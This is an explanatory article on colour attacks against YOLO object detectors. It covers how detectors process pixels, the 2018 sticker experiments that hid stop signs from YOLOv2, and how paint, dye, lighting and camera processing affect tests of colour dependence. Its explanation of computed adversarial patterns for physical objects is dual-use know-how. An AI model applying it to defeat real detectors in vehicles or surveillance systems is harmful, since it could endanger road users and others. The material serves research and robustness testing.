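# Colour attacks on YOLO object detectors: how painted, marked or dyed objects are tested and what the tests show

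## How YOLO detects objects and what counts as a colour attack

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of neural networks that find objects in colour images. For each object, the network outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Joseph Redmon and co-workers introduced the first version in 2016. Its successors now run in robots, vehicles and surveillance systems, largely because they are fast enough for live video.

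A colour attack changes the colours of an object so that the detector misses it, gives it the wrong label or puts the box in the wrong place. The attacker can use paint, marker ink, dye or any other colourant. An algorithm may choose the colours by searching for an arrangement that lowers the detector's scores, or someone may simply paint a car green. Results from algorithm-chosen colours are poor evidence about ordinary paint, because a search can find weaknesses that an ordinary coat of paint would exploit only by chance.

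### One image, from pixels to boxes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. A pixel on a stop sign might have the values 180, 30 and 40. Before detection starts, the software resizes the image to a fixed size, commonly 640 by 640 pixels, and rescales the numbers. Most YOLO versions resize images automatically by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026, *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*). A thin marker line on a distant object can therefore fade into the colour around it before the network processes the image.

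The network then applies convolutions. A convolution slides a small window, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the 27 numbers under the window (nine pixels, three colours) by 27 weights and adds up the products. One set of weights gives a large sum where red borders on white, another where a dark line runs diagonally. Later layers repeat the operation on the sums from earlier layers, combining edges into outlines and textures, and those into evidence for wheels or letters. The weights come from training on labelled photographs. Because the same sums carry both colour and shape, new paint alters them from the first layer on. Whether it alters the final answer depends on how strongly training has tied that class of object to colour.

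Engineers divide the network into a backbone, which extracts these features, a neck, which merges fine and coarse ones, and a head, which turns them into boxes. The boxes are easiest to count in YOLOv2, from December 2016. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes its output as a 19 by 19 grid laid over the image, with five boxes for each of the 361 cells, or 1,805 in all. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, a probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. Since YOLOv3, in 2018, YOLO models have predicted at several scales. A current model with a 640-pixel input typically uses three grids, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, for a total of 8,400 candidate boxes. The fine grid mainly detects small or distant objects and the coarse grid large ones, so a painted car may be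 detected by different grids as it approaches the camera.

Nearly all of those candidate boxes cover background. The software removes most of them by discarding every box whose confidence score falls below a chosen threshold, often 0.25. This threshold strongly affects the results of colour tests. With a threshold of 0.25, a car is still detected if paint lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.30, even though the paint has had a large effect on the network. A further drop of 0.06 removes the car from the list of detections.

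Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting other boxes that overlap it too much, then repeating this with the highest-scoring box that remains. NMS measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, NMS would delete the lower-scoring one.

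Some recent versions can skip this step. YOLOv10, released in May 2024, has two branches that are trained together. One produces many candidates per object, and the other learns to produce a single box for each. Only the second is used for detection. The current release, YOLO26, dates from 14 January 2026, according to Vina's *Why Ultralytics YOLO26 removes NMS and how that changes deployment*. Its developer, Ultralytics, has announced a successor, YOLO27, but has not set a launch date or released any weights.

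YOLO26 also has two heads. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) presented the NMS-free head as the model's native route and the many-candidate head as an option for work that needs more accuracy. But the Ultralytics software now uses the many-candidate head with NMS unless the user switches it off, so two laboratories that both report a test of "YOLO26" may have run different heads. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, the NMS-free head scores 0.6 to 0.8 points lower in mean average precision, the field's usual accuracy measure. This small difference on ordinary images doesn't show how the heads compare on painted objects, where they could well fail at different points.

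All of these models are single-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes together in one pass through the network. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. Researchers often include them in attack studies, usually to test a pattern made for YOLO on a second detector.

### Recolouring, computed patterns and patches

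The general term for an input change that makes a network fail is an adversarial perturbation. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write it as a quantity δ that the attacker adds to an image x so that the detector's output for x + δ is wrong. The attacker looks for the best such change, δ*, by solving

δ* = arg min over δ of L(x + δ, y; Θ), subject to d(x + δ, x) < ε

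Here y is the correct set of boxes and labels, Θ is the network's weights, and L is a loss, a number that falls as the detector's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The condition on the right keeps the distance d between the altered and original images below a budget ε. In purely digital attacks, ε is often so small that people cannot see the change. Attacks on real objects seldom keep the change that small. The 2018 stop-sign patterns were plainly visible, and Eykholt and colleagues required only that they resemble graffiti or odd lighting.

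The "arg min" distinguishes a computed pattern from recolouring. Recolouring means changing an object's colour without using a detector to calculate the change, such as respraying a red car blue, dyeing a white shirt brown or scribbling on a sign with a marker. If the detector then fails, the likely explanation is that its training photographs contained few objects of that class in that colour, or that the new colour blends into the background. A computed pattern is the output of an optimisation like the one above, which someone then prints or paints on the object. Its individual colours may look ordinary, because the effect comes from how they are arranged.

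A patch placed near the object is a separate case because it leaves the object's own surface unchanged. It can still affect detection because a detector processes the whole scene and uses an object's surroundings. Many researchers also use "patch" for a sticker on the object itself, so a reader has to check which surface carried the colours before counting a result as evidence about colour change.

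The distinction between recolouring and computing can be unclear in practice. A tester who photographs one car in forty colours, runs the detector on each and reports only the worst result has carried out a small search against that detector, even though the colours came from a paint catalogue. The result across all forty colours is a fair measure of recolouring.

### Kinds of failure, kinds of test

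An attacked detector can miss an object (which Nguyen and colleagues call vanishing), give it the wrong class, or give it the right class but a badly placed box. Suppose someone paints the rear half of a van and the detector draws its box around the front half only. The predicted box lies inside the true one and covers half its area, so the IoU is 0.5, the minimum that many evaluations use for a correct detection. Nguyen and colleagues count shrunken boxes as vanishing, but it is better to count them separately in paint tests, because a tally of "detected" and "not detected" would overlook them. Attackers can also aim for fabrication, in which the detector reports objects that do not exist. Enough fabricated boxes will slow down NMS and delay a live system.

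In a digital test, software changes the pixels of a photograph or renders a three-dimensional model in new colours. In a physical test, the experimenter alters a real object and photographs it. Digital tests are cheap and repeatable, and they allow exact comparisons in which only the colour changes. But the experimenter has to assume that the chosen colours would survive printing or painting, the day's light and the camera. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, which Eykholt and colleagues illustrate by showing a printed and photographed pattern beside its digital original. Simulating realistic light and viewing angles brings digital tests closer to physical ones, but the simulation needs checking too. Nguyen and colleagues observe that one simulation study of stickers on road signs never measured how closely its images matched real ones.

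Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's design and weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel raises or lowers the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the resulting boxes and scores; others compute a pattern against a substitute detector and hope it also works on the real target, which is called transfer. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system, perhaps the design but not the weights. Plain recolouring requires no knowledge of the detector. Nguyen and colleagues rate black-box attacks as the hardest to carry out and grey-box attacks as typically weaker than white-box ones. A white-box success rate is therefore close to the worst case for the object and conditions tested, and a system whose weights are secret will often do better.

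### From fooling classifiers to hiding a stop sign

Researchers fooled image classifiers with physical objects before they fooled detectors, because the two systems are structured differently. A classifier labels a picture of one object, normally cropped and centred, so the attacker only has to make one wrong label score higher than the right one. To hide a stop sign from YOLOv2, the attacker must push the stop-sign score below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes, because one box above it is enough for a detection. Eykholt and colleagues therefore used the highest stop-sign probability in any box as their loss.

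Movement also makes an attack harder. As a car approaches a sign, the sign moves across the grid, grows and changes angle, and the same colours have to work throughout. The surrounding scene may also help the detector find the sign when its face is disfigured. But drawing on a wide area of the image can also make a detector more vulnerable. Nguyen and colleagues cite a comparison in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack than single-stage ones. They connect this with the larger receptive field (the area of the image that influences one feature) in single-stage detectors such as YOLOv4, which leaves the network more exposed to a local disturbance.

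In an early trial, Lu and co-workers printed adversarial road signs on paper, showed them to YOLO and concluded that fooling it with physical objects was very hard. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues replied later in 2017 with a short paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. They put computed stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it. With the default threshold of 0.25, YOLOv2 detected the sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The note included a few images and a video but no success rates.

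The 2018 paper tested patterns computed with full access to YOLOv2. It tried them as a poster covering a whole stop sign and as a pair of rectangular stickers on a real stop sign, and counted the video frames in which the detector failed to report a stop sign.

| Computed pattern | Indoor frames fooled | Outdoor frames fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Two stickers on a real sign | 85% | 63.5% |

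The attack worked at distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). The result is more impressive because the team set its detection threshold at 0.1, well below the default, so even a sign that scored only 0.15 counted as detected. However, neighbouring video frames show almost the same view, so hundreds of frames amount to far fewer independent trials. The team also left moving vehicles to later work. Both forms of the attack added new edges and shapes to the sign along with new colours. The percentages are a good measure of what a computed pattern could do to a 2016 detector, but they don't measure the effect of painting a sign evenly in another colour.

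Later research on computed colours followed the pattern of two further trials in the same paper. In the first, stickers that people would take for harmless decoration made the detector report stop signs that were not there, though the team called these results preliminary. In the second, the researchers tested the poster on Faster R-CNN, whose weights they had not used to design it. The poster fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors, as often as it had fooled YOLOv2, but in only 40.2% outdoors.

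## What paint, marker and dye change in the camera image

A colourant can affect a detector only by changing pixel values, and those values depend on the light and the camera as well as on the surface. *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric* (2020) gives the usual formula for a matt surface:

ρₖ = ∫ E(λ) S(λ) Qₖ(λ) dλ, for k = red, green, blue

λ is the wavelength, from about 400 to 700 nanometres for visible light. E is the amount of light arriving at each wavelength, S is the reflectance of the surface (the fraction of that light it reflects), and Qₖ is the sensitivity of one camera channel. The value of that channel is the product of E, S and Qₖ at each wavelength, added up over all wavelengths.

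Paint and dye change only S, but the camera records the whole product, so a different lamp can shift a pixel as much as a different paint. The three totals also lose most of the detail in a full spectrum. Two blue paints made from different pigments can therefore match in daylight and differ under a shop's lamps, an effect called metamerism. Sharma and Trussell's *Digital Color Imaging* gives the example of fabrics that match under one light and clash under another. Similarly, two paints that a tester matches by eye indoors may differ in colour outdoors.

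Splitting the spectrum into red, green and blue bands, with white light of strength 1 in each, simplifies calculations by hand. Each channel value then equals the reflectance in its band.

### Opaque paint and transparent dye

Opaque paint replaces the old surface's reflectance with its own. Its pigment particles scatter or absorb light before it reaches the old surface, so a blue paint that reflects 10% of red, 20% of green and 60% of blue light does so over yellow metal, white plastic or black rubber. Paint makers test this by coating a panel that is part black and part white. They consider the hiding complete when the coat over black reflects at least 98% as much light as the coat over white, which a thin first coat often doesn't achieve.

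A transparent dye or marker ink multiplies the old reflectance instead. Light passes through the coloured layer, reflects off the original surface and passes through the layer again on its way out. Sharma and Trussell model this for prints on paper by doubling the optical density of the layer, which has the same effect as squaring the fraction of light that it lets through. Take a yellow surface and a blue dye:

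| | Red | Green | Blue | Hue | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow surface | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 50° | 0.69 |
| Light passed by the dye, one crossing | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | | |
| Light passed by the dye, two crossings | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.81 | | |
| Dyed surface | 0.128 | 0.252 | 0.162 | 136° | 0.22 |

Hue is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. On the dyed surface, green has the highest value and red the lowest, so the hue is 120 + 60 × (0.162 − 0.128) / (0.252 − 0.128), or about 136°. Luminance, the brightness a person would see, is 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue.

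The blue dye has turned the yellow surface dark green and removed about two thirds of its luminance. If a detector now misses the object, the cause may be the new hue, or the object may be too dark. Darkness alone could plausibly matter, since *Evaluating an Adaptive Multispectral Turret System for Autonomous Tracking* (2025) reports a mean detection confidence of 71% for white mugs and 61% for black ones. But those averages include unlit scenes and images blended with a thermal camera's output, so they are only weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

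A transparent layer can only remove light, so the result depends on the colour underneath. The same dye gives (0.144, 0.324, 0.729), a clear blue, on white cotton that reflects 0.90 in every band, but changes almost nothing on black rubber. The description "dyed blue" is therefore incomplete without the object's starting colour. This calculation doesn't work for highlighter inks because they fluoresce, absorbing light at one wavelength and emitting it at another.

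Most real colourants fall between the two cases. Sharma and Trussell warn that the transparent-layer model is not a reasonable approximation for printers, partly because typical colourants scatter some light. They prefer Kubelka–Munk theory, which describes a colourant by how strongly it absorbs and scatters light, though it also leaves out some interactions between the colourant and the material beneath. The multiplication shows the direction of a colour change, but the tester has to colour a sample and measure it to find the size of the change.

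The numbers in an image file also differ from the reflectances in the table, because cameras store brightness on a curve that gives more steps to dark tones. In the common sRGB format, the yellow surface becomes (231, 218, 124) and the dyed one (100, 137, 112). The green value falls by 37%, although the green light falls by 64%. Hues calculated from the file values are 53° and 139°, so a tester needs to state whether they used file values or reflectances.

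### Gloss, streaks, lost markings and uneven colour

Paint or ink usually changes how shiny a surface is. In *Real Cameras are Radiometric*, Harder, Seegräber and colleagues (2026) calibrated cameras by photographing printed targets and gave the inked and blank areas separate roughness values, reasoning that ink fills the tiny pits in the print and makes it more mirror-like. In a photograph, gloss appears as bright patches the colour of the lamp, whatever the colour of the paint, and these patches move when the camera moves. Gloss paint on a matt object therefore adds shapes as well as colour, so a painting test needs controls for gloss and brightness.

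Where marker strokes overlap, light crosses the ink four times. With the dye from the table, the overlap has a colour of (0.020, 0.091, 0.131), with a luminance of only 0.08 and a hue of 202°. This is a very dark greenish blue, while a single stroke is dark green. At close range the camera records stripes, and a detector picks up their edges along with those of the object.

Cardboard, raw wood and untreated cotton absorb ink unevenly. On waxy or greasy surfaces, water-based ink forms beads with bare gaps between them. If the gaps are smaller than a pixel, the camera blends the colours of the ink and the bare surface. *Ink Flow Patterns In Multi Color Inkjet Images* (2019) models patchy ink as an average of the two reflectances, weighted by the area each covers. If the blue dye takes on 60% of the yellow surface, the average is (0.397, 0.431, 0.177), a yellowish green with a hue of 68°. The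 hue moves only 18 of the possible 86 degrees because the bare yellow reflects much more light than the dyed areas.

Opaque paint also hides lettering, logos, wood grain and the lines between panels. If a detector misses a stop sign that has been painted over, the cause may be the loss of the word rather than the loss of the red. Dye leaves markings visible but fainter. On the yellow surface, dyeing reduces the luminance difference between black letters, which reflect 4% of the light, and their surroundings from 0.65 to 0.21.

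The background also matters, since a green car stands out more against snow than against a hedge. In *ColorSense*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2022) labelled the main colour of the object and of the background in 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image classifiers. Every type of classifier they tried was least accurate when the two colours were the same. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of photographs was 2 to 3 percentage points overall and 3.4 to 6.9 points for land vehicles. Because the groups contained different photographs, some of the gap may come from other things, such as animals that are hard to see in any colour. Still, the study suggests that the results of a colour test against one background may not carry over to another.

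### White balance, exposure, coloured light and compression

White balance is meant to remove the colour of the light, so that white paper looks white both in sunshine and under a lamp. The camera estimates the light's colour and multiplies each channel by its own gain. A matrix then converts the sensor's colours into standard ones, as *Dark-ISP* (2025) describes. For paint tests, the estimate is the least reliable of these steps.

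The simplest estimation method, explained in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey. A large painted object breaks that assumption. If the yellow object from the table fills half the frame in front of a grey wall that reflects 0.40 in every band, the frame averages (0.60, 0.55, 0.30). To turn that average grey, the camera nearly doubles the blue channel, and the wall comes out distinctly blue, at (0.37, 0.40, 0.73). When the object is dyed and photographed again, the same wall comes out pinkish, at (0.49, 0.40, 0.46). The before and after photographs now differ everywhere, although the experimenter changed only the object.

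In *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026), the grey-average method and a close variant did much worse in an indoor scene after added objects or changed reflectances biased the average. Newer methods learn from large sets of photographs, but they also struggle when a scene has few colours. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (2025) shows such a scene as its example of the worst 5% of results. A single painted object filmed against a plain wall also has few colours.

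White balance errors can change what a network recognises. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated wrong white balance settings on ImageNet photographs, which lowered the accuracy of each of six classifiers by 10 to 11 percentage points. Networks that label every pixel lost only 2 to 3 points. Neither experiment used a detector, and many of the simulated colour casts were strong, so the figures don't transfer directly to YOLO. They are still a good reason to set a fixed white balance by hand before comparing paints.

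Automatic exposure can offset part of the darkening from a dye. Exposure applies the same gain to all three colour channels. *RawVLA* (2026) expresses this gain as a power of two, so each step doubles the brightness. The dyed surface is about 1.6 steps darker than the yellow one. If the object fills most of the frame, the camera may make up most of that difference, which also brightens the remaining background.

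Overexposure also changes hue, because each colour channel in an image file has a maximum value. If the yellow surface becomes 50% brighter, its channels should be (1.20, 1.05, 0.30), but the file can store only (1.00, 1.00, 0.30). The hue therefore shifts from 50° to 60°, although the paint is the same. A real sensor's response flattens gradually near its limit, so the distortion can begin before any pixel reaches the maximum. *RAWild* (2026) includes this gradual flattening in its simulated images.

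Coloured light multiplies every reflectance in the scene. Under an orange lamp of strength (1.0, 0.7, 0.4), the dark green surface gives (0.128, 0.176, 0.065), an olive colour with a hue of 86°. Ideal white balance would divide out the lamp's colour, but one set of gains can't correct two lights at once, as when the sun shines on one side of a car and only blue skylight reaches the other. Correcting a saved file is harder still, because colour errors are difficult to undo after the camera has applied its nonlinear processing, according to earlier evidence cited in *CHROMA-MILL* (2026). An attacker can also use a coloured lamp or a projector in place of a colourant.

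JPEG compression affects fine colour detail most. The format separates brightness from colour and often stores the colour at a lower resolution, since people barely notice the loss. How much lower depends on the software and its quality setting. According to *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024), the encoder MozJPEG keeps full colour resolution at a quality of 90 or above, halves it horizontally from 80 to 89, and halves it in both directions below 80, so that four neighbouring pixels share one colour value. A thin red marker line on a grey surface of equal brightness will then bleed into its surroundings, while a black line of the same width stays fairly sharp. Two laboratories that photograph the same marked sign but use different JPEG settings could therefore give their detectors noticeably different lines.

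### Screen colours that paint and ink cannot match

Every device and set of colourants has a gamut, the range of colours it can produce. A screen makes pure blue by emitting blue light and almost no red or green. Blue paint always reflects some red and green, and it can't reflect more blue light than falls on it. Paint therefore can't match the brightest, purest screen colours.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared each scanned colour with the one they had requested. The median error was 14.4 on a standard scale of perceived colour difference. Sharma and Trussell put the smallest difference that people notice at about 2.3 on an older version of that scale. Average chroma, the distance of a colour from grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7, a loss of about 46%. These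 figures apply to one printer and one material, and would differ for another pair. But with an error this size, a digital test of a vivid pattern may have used colours that the printed object never had.

Images still change when they are printed on better equipment. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed the prints with three cameras. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed from the digital original. That percentage overstates the effect of printing, because repeat photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, also differed in 78% of their pixels. The size of the differences is more informative. The largest difference in any pixel value averaged 221 out of 255 for the prints and 75 for the repeat photographs, although a single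 extreme pixel can determine that number.

One way to reduce the mismatch between digital and photographed colours is to start with existing materials. *ColorFD* (2026) used patches cut from coloured paper in 75 predefined colours. The photographed colours deviated only slightly from their digital versions.

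## Finding out whether a detector depends on colour

Painting an object changes its gloss, markings and brightness along with its colour, so a detector's failure on a painted object doesn't prove that it was using colour. Software can change colour with far fewer side effects. A tester can remove colour from existing photographs, rotate every hue, give known objects the wrong colour, or train a second detector without colour and compare the two.

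Colour can help a detector separate an object from its background, as with an orange life jacket at sea, or identify the object, as with ripe and unripe tomatoes. New paint can make either task harder.

### Removing the colour

The quickest check is to convert the test images to greyscale and run the detector again. The software copies each grey value into all three colour channels.

The formula used to convert an image to greyscale affects the result. The usual formula weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, because people see green light as brighter. Others take a plain average. Suppose a stop sign with pixel values of (180, 30, 40) stands in front of a hedge at (60, 110, 50). The weighted formula makes the sign darker than the hedge (76 against 88), while the plain average makes it lighter (83 against 73). Both formulas reduce a strong contrast between red and green to about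 ten grey levels. Greyscale can therefore weaken an object's outline, so a detector might miss this sign even if it would accept a stop sign of any colour.

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, trained a small YOLO model on KITTI, a collection of street photographs taken from a car. On greyscale copies of the test images, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.874 to 0.814. Mean confidence fell only from 0.844 to 0.816, but missed predictions rose to 14.3%.

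The team then pasted a picture of a cardboard box over each pedestrian's upper body. Average precision was almost the same in colour (0.791) and greyscale (0.784), but the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian, or its confidence dropped by more than 0.5, rose from 8.3% to 26.8%. Average precision depends on how the detector ranks its detections, so it can stay nearly the same when confidence falls generally. A greyscale test should therefore report both average precision and the share of frames with a miss or a large drop in confidence.

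These losses may have occurred because the model relied on colour, or because it performed poorly on a kind of image that wasn't in its training data. Henriksson and colleagues didn't train a model on greyscale images, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two causes.

Unfamiliar input can cause a large drop in performance by itself. In *A Kernel-Aware Regularization Model for Chromatic-Robust Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 on VOC2007, a standard set of everyday photographs, once in colour and once in greyscale. They then tested every model on both kinds of image. The colour-trained models mostly held up on greyscale images. The greyscale-trained models did much worse on colour images, with an average gap of 0.140 in AP50, and their results varied widely between training runs. They did worse even though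 fine-tuning had given them no colour to rely on and the colour images contained more information than the images they were trained on.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the network's first layer. They split each pixel into its average brightness L and three deviations from it, r, g and b, which add up to zero. For one pixel, a filter with weights u, v and w for red, green and blue then has the output

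(u + v + w) × L + u × r + v × g + w × b

In some filters the three weights add up to almost zero, so the filter responds to colour and hardly at all to brightness. For example, weights of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 give about 0.29 on the red of the stop sign and zero on any grey. YOLO26's first layer has seven filters whose weights add up to between −0.05 and 0.05.

The next step, batch normalisation, divides each filter's output by its typical spread in the training data. During training on greyscale images, the colour filters produce almost nothing, so the recorded spread becomes tiny. If the variance shrinks a hundredfold, the stop sign's red in a colour image produces a signal ten times too strong. Wang and colleagues found variances that had shrunk by orders of magnitude, though they don't attribute the differences between runs to this alone. A colour-trained detector has a milder problem on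 greyscale images, because its colour filters produce little output.

A small drop on greyscale images is therefore good evidence that a detector can work without colour on those photographs, while a large drop is ambiguous. Even a small drop doesn't guarantee that the detector will tolerate the wrong colour, because a green stop sign may give it evidence against the class, whereas a grey one only lacks some of the evidence for it.

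### Training a second detector in greyscale

Training and testing a second detector in greyscale helps to show whether a colour-trained detector does worse on greyscale images because the colour is missing or because of the way it was trained. Suppose the colour-trained detector has an mAP of 0.80 on colour images and 0.65 on greyscale ones, and the greyscale-trained detector scores 0.78 on greyscale images. Colour then adds only 0.02 to what a detector can achieve on this task, so most of the colour-trained detector's 0.15 loss comes from its training. If the greyscale-trained detector had also scored 0.65, the missing colour would explain the whole loss.

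Varga, Koch and Zell (2022), in *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs*, made this comparison on three collections of aerial images. They used YOLOv4, two other single-stage detectors (EfficientDet and CenterNet) and the two-stage Faster R-CNN, some in several sizes. For the colour comparison, they trained each configuration three times from different random starting points, without pretrained weights, which would have favoured colour images.

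| Collection | Content | Did colour improve detection? |
|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | City traffic filmed from drones | No |
| DOTA | Very small objects in satellite images | Only for the two largest models |
| SeaDronesSee | People and boats in open water, filmed from drones | Yes, for every model |

Varga and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the colours vary. A car in VisDrone can be any colour, and so can its surroundings, so shape and texture are more useful than colour. At sea the background is always a mix of blue and green, and almost anything of another colour is worth detecting. This explanation is plausible, but the team inferred it from the differences between collections and didn't recolour any objects or compare results for cars of different colours.

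In a later trial in the same study, the team combined greyscale with JPEG compression and a reduction to 16 brightness levels on VisDrone. This lowered YOLOv4's AP50 from 24.5 to 23.6, a relative loss of about 4%, and the other models lost 5% to 7%. On DOTA, where the team kept the colour and applied only the other two changes, YOLOv4 lost 14.5%. The two datasets differ in many ways, but removing colour can't have accounted for much of the small loss on VisDrone.

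Colour also adds little to face recognition. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) reports that networks trained on greyscale images were essentially as accurate on colour photographs as networks trained on colour images. Colours vary between photographs of the same person, so they are a poor guide to identity. Greyscale training therefore doesn't always cause the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues observed.

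This comparison measures how useful colour is for a task, but it can't show whether a particular detector trained on colour images uses colour. A model trained on VisDrone in colour could still have learned that most cars are white, grey or black, and might give a bright green car a lower score.

### Rotating the hues

Hue rotation keeps the image colourful but makes the colours wrong. Rotating every hue by 120°, for instance, makes red objects green, green ones blue and blue ones red. It is hard to rotate hues without also changing the brightness.

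Many programs rotate hue in the HSV system, where "value" is the largest of the red, green and blue channels. A 180° rotation turns the yellow surface from the dye example, (0.80, 0.70, 0.20), into a blue of (0.20, 0.30, 0.80). Its HSV value is still 0.80, but its luminance has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, so a detector that misses the blue object may be reacting to the darkness rather than the hue.

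A better method separates luminance from colour and rotates only the colour part. This can still change the colour's purity, because a screen's purest blue has a luminance of just 0.07, so a blue as bright as the yellow surface has to be pale. A tester can record luminance and purity and leave out rotations that change either one too much.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, tested an ordinary image classifier trained on ImageNet with hue-rotated and greyscale images. Its accuracy dropped sharply at some rotation angles, so a test at a single angle can miss a dependence on colour. In greyscale, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%.

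They also trained a second classifier partly to copy the predictions of a model that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. Its accuracy stayed steady at all angles and fell by 5.1 percentage points in greyscale, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary classifier. On normal colour images, it was 4.2 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier therefore probably gained something from colour, although the second also differed in its preference for shape over texture. Neither classifier had to find an object's position, so the figures don't apply to YOLO.

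Niżeniec and colleagues included hue shifts in their 2026 comparison of detectors for robots. They trained YOLO versions 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11 to find 23 kinds of workshop tool, then tested them on distorted copies of 162 photographs. Hue shifts, blur and mild noise were among the distortions that the models handled best. Strong noise and large changes in brightness harmed detection more.

But the training images had also included hue shifts, from 15° to 180° in steps of 33°. The test used shifts from 15° to 345° in steps of 66°, so three of its six shifts (15°, 81° and 147°) had also occurred in training, and a fourth, 345°, is only 15° away from the original colours. The result shows that YOLO can learn to tolerate hue changes seen in training, but it provides little evidence about how a detector trained on ordinary photographs would perform. The team left hue shifts out of its tests on the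 much more varied COCO photographs because they can produce unrealistic colours, such as odd skin tones.

All of these experiments rotated the hue of the whole image, whereas painting a car changes only the car. When the sky turns pink and the grass turns blue, the detector may lose the context that normally helps it, and the contrast between object and background also changes.

### Giving known objects the wrong colour

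The digital check closest to painting an object is to change only that object's colour in an image. The tester needs an exact outline of the object, which the dataset's labels often provide. Software then replaces the hue inside the outline but keeps each pixel's luminance, which preserves shadows, lettering and panel lines. Because editing can leave a visible seam, the tester also needs a control image in which the object is recoloured to another of its normal colours. If the detector finds a red apple recoloured green but misses the same apple recoloured blue, the unusual colour is the likely cause.

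Two recent projects list typical and untypical colours of objects. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) has typical colours for 199 objects and implausible ones for 215, but leaves out objects that are typically black or white. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) covers 708 classes and ten colours, including black and white, with about five photographs per class. It draws on Wikidata, an open database, and keeps only objects with a single listed colour. Although the projects study models that combine images with language and networks that turn images into features, their lists could also be used to test YOLO, since COCO's 80 classes include bananas, oranges, carrots, fire hydrants and stop signs.

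A colour test should leave the background unchanged. In *Exploring Shape and Texture Bias in Object Detection*, Kim, Kim and Lee tested altered objects with the original background, an altered background and no background. YOLOv8 performed considerably worse whenever they altered or removed the background, whatever they had done to the object. Anyone who cuts out a recoloured object and tests it on plain white could easily mistake this effect for dependence on colour.

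In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested YOLOX, a relative of YOLO, and two detectors of other designs. Scrambling the pieces of an object lowered the scores more than changing its texture or reducing the image to three colours. This suggests that shape matters more to detectors than surface appearance, but the study is small and had no common scale for checking that the distortions were equally strong. However, all three detectors did better on scrambled kites than on kites with altered surfaces. A kite is often a small bright patch against the sky, so colour may make it stand out. This is only a guess, because the alterations also changed texture.

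### Which objects should be most vulnerable

These results suggest the hypothesis that recolouring does the most harm when a class has a typical colour in the training data, as fruit and road signs do, or when colour separates the object from its background. It should do the least harm to classes that come in many colours, such as cars. The reasoning is that training strengthens any feature that predicts the right answer, and red is much better evidence for a stop sign than for a car.

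**Colour against the background.** The evidence is strongest for this kind of dependence on colour. At sea, every detector that Varga and colleagues trained did better with colour. *Detection of Solanum betaceum Cav fruit maturity using YOLO11-based deep learning* reports that YOLO11 found 99% of ripe tree tomatoes and 92% of unripe ones, which are green. It mistook the other 8% of the green fruit for background. When it mistook background for fruit, it labelled it "green fruit" 86% of the time. Unripe fruit resembles the leaves in texture as well as colour, so colour may not explain the whole difference.

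ColorSense, a study that sorted ImageNet photographs by object and background colour, tested in two ways whether colour contrast affects accuracy. Chiu and colleagues first compared only photographs of similar average brightness. ResNet-50, a common classifier, still scored 73.6% when object and background had the same colour and 77.9% when their colours contrasted strongly. They then converted the photographs to greyscale, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Colour contrast therefore matters, but the photographs with matching colours are also harder for some other reason.

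The same pattern appeared in a task closer to detection, where a model had to locate the object as well as name it. The difference was small: with a required IoU of 0.5, the model succeeded on 73.1% of the high-contrast photographs and 70.8% of those with matching colours.

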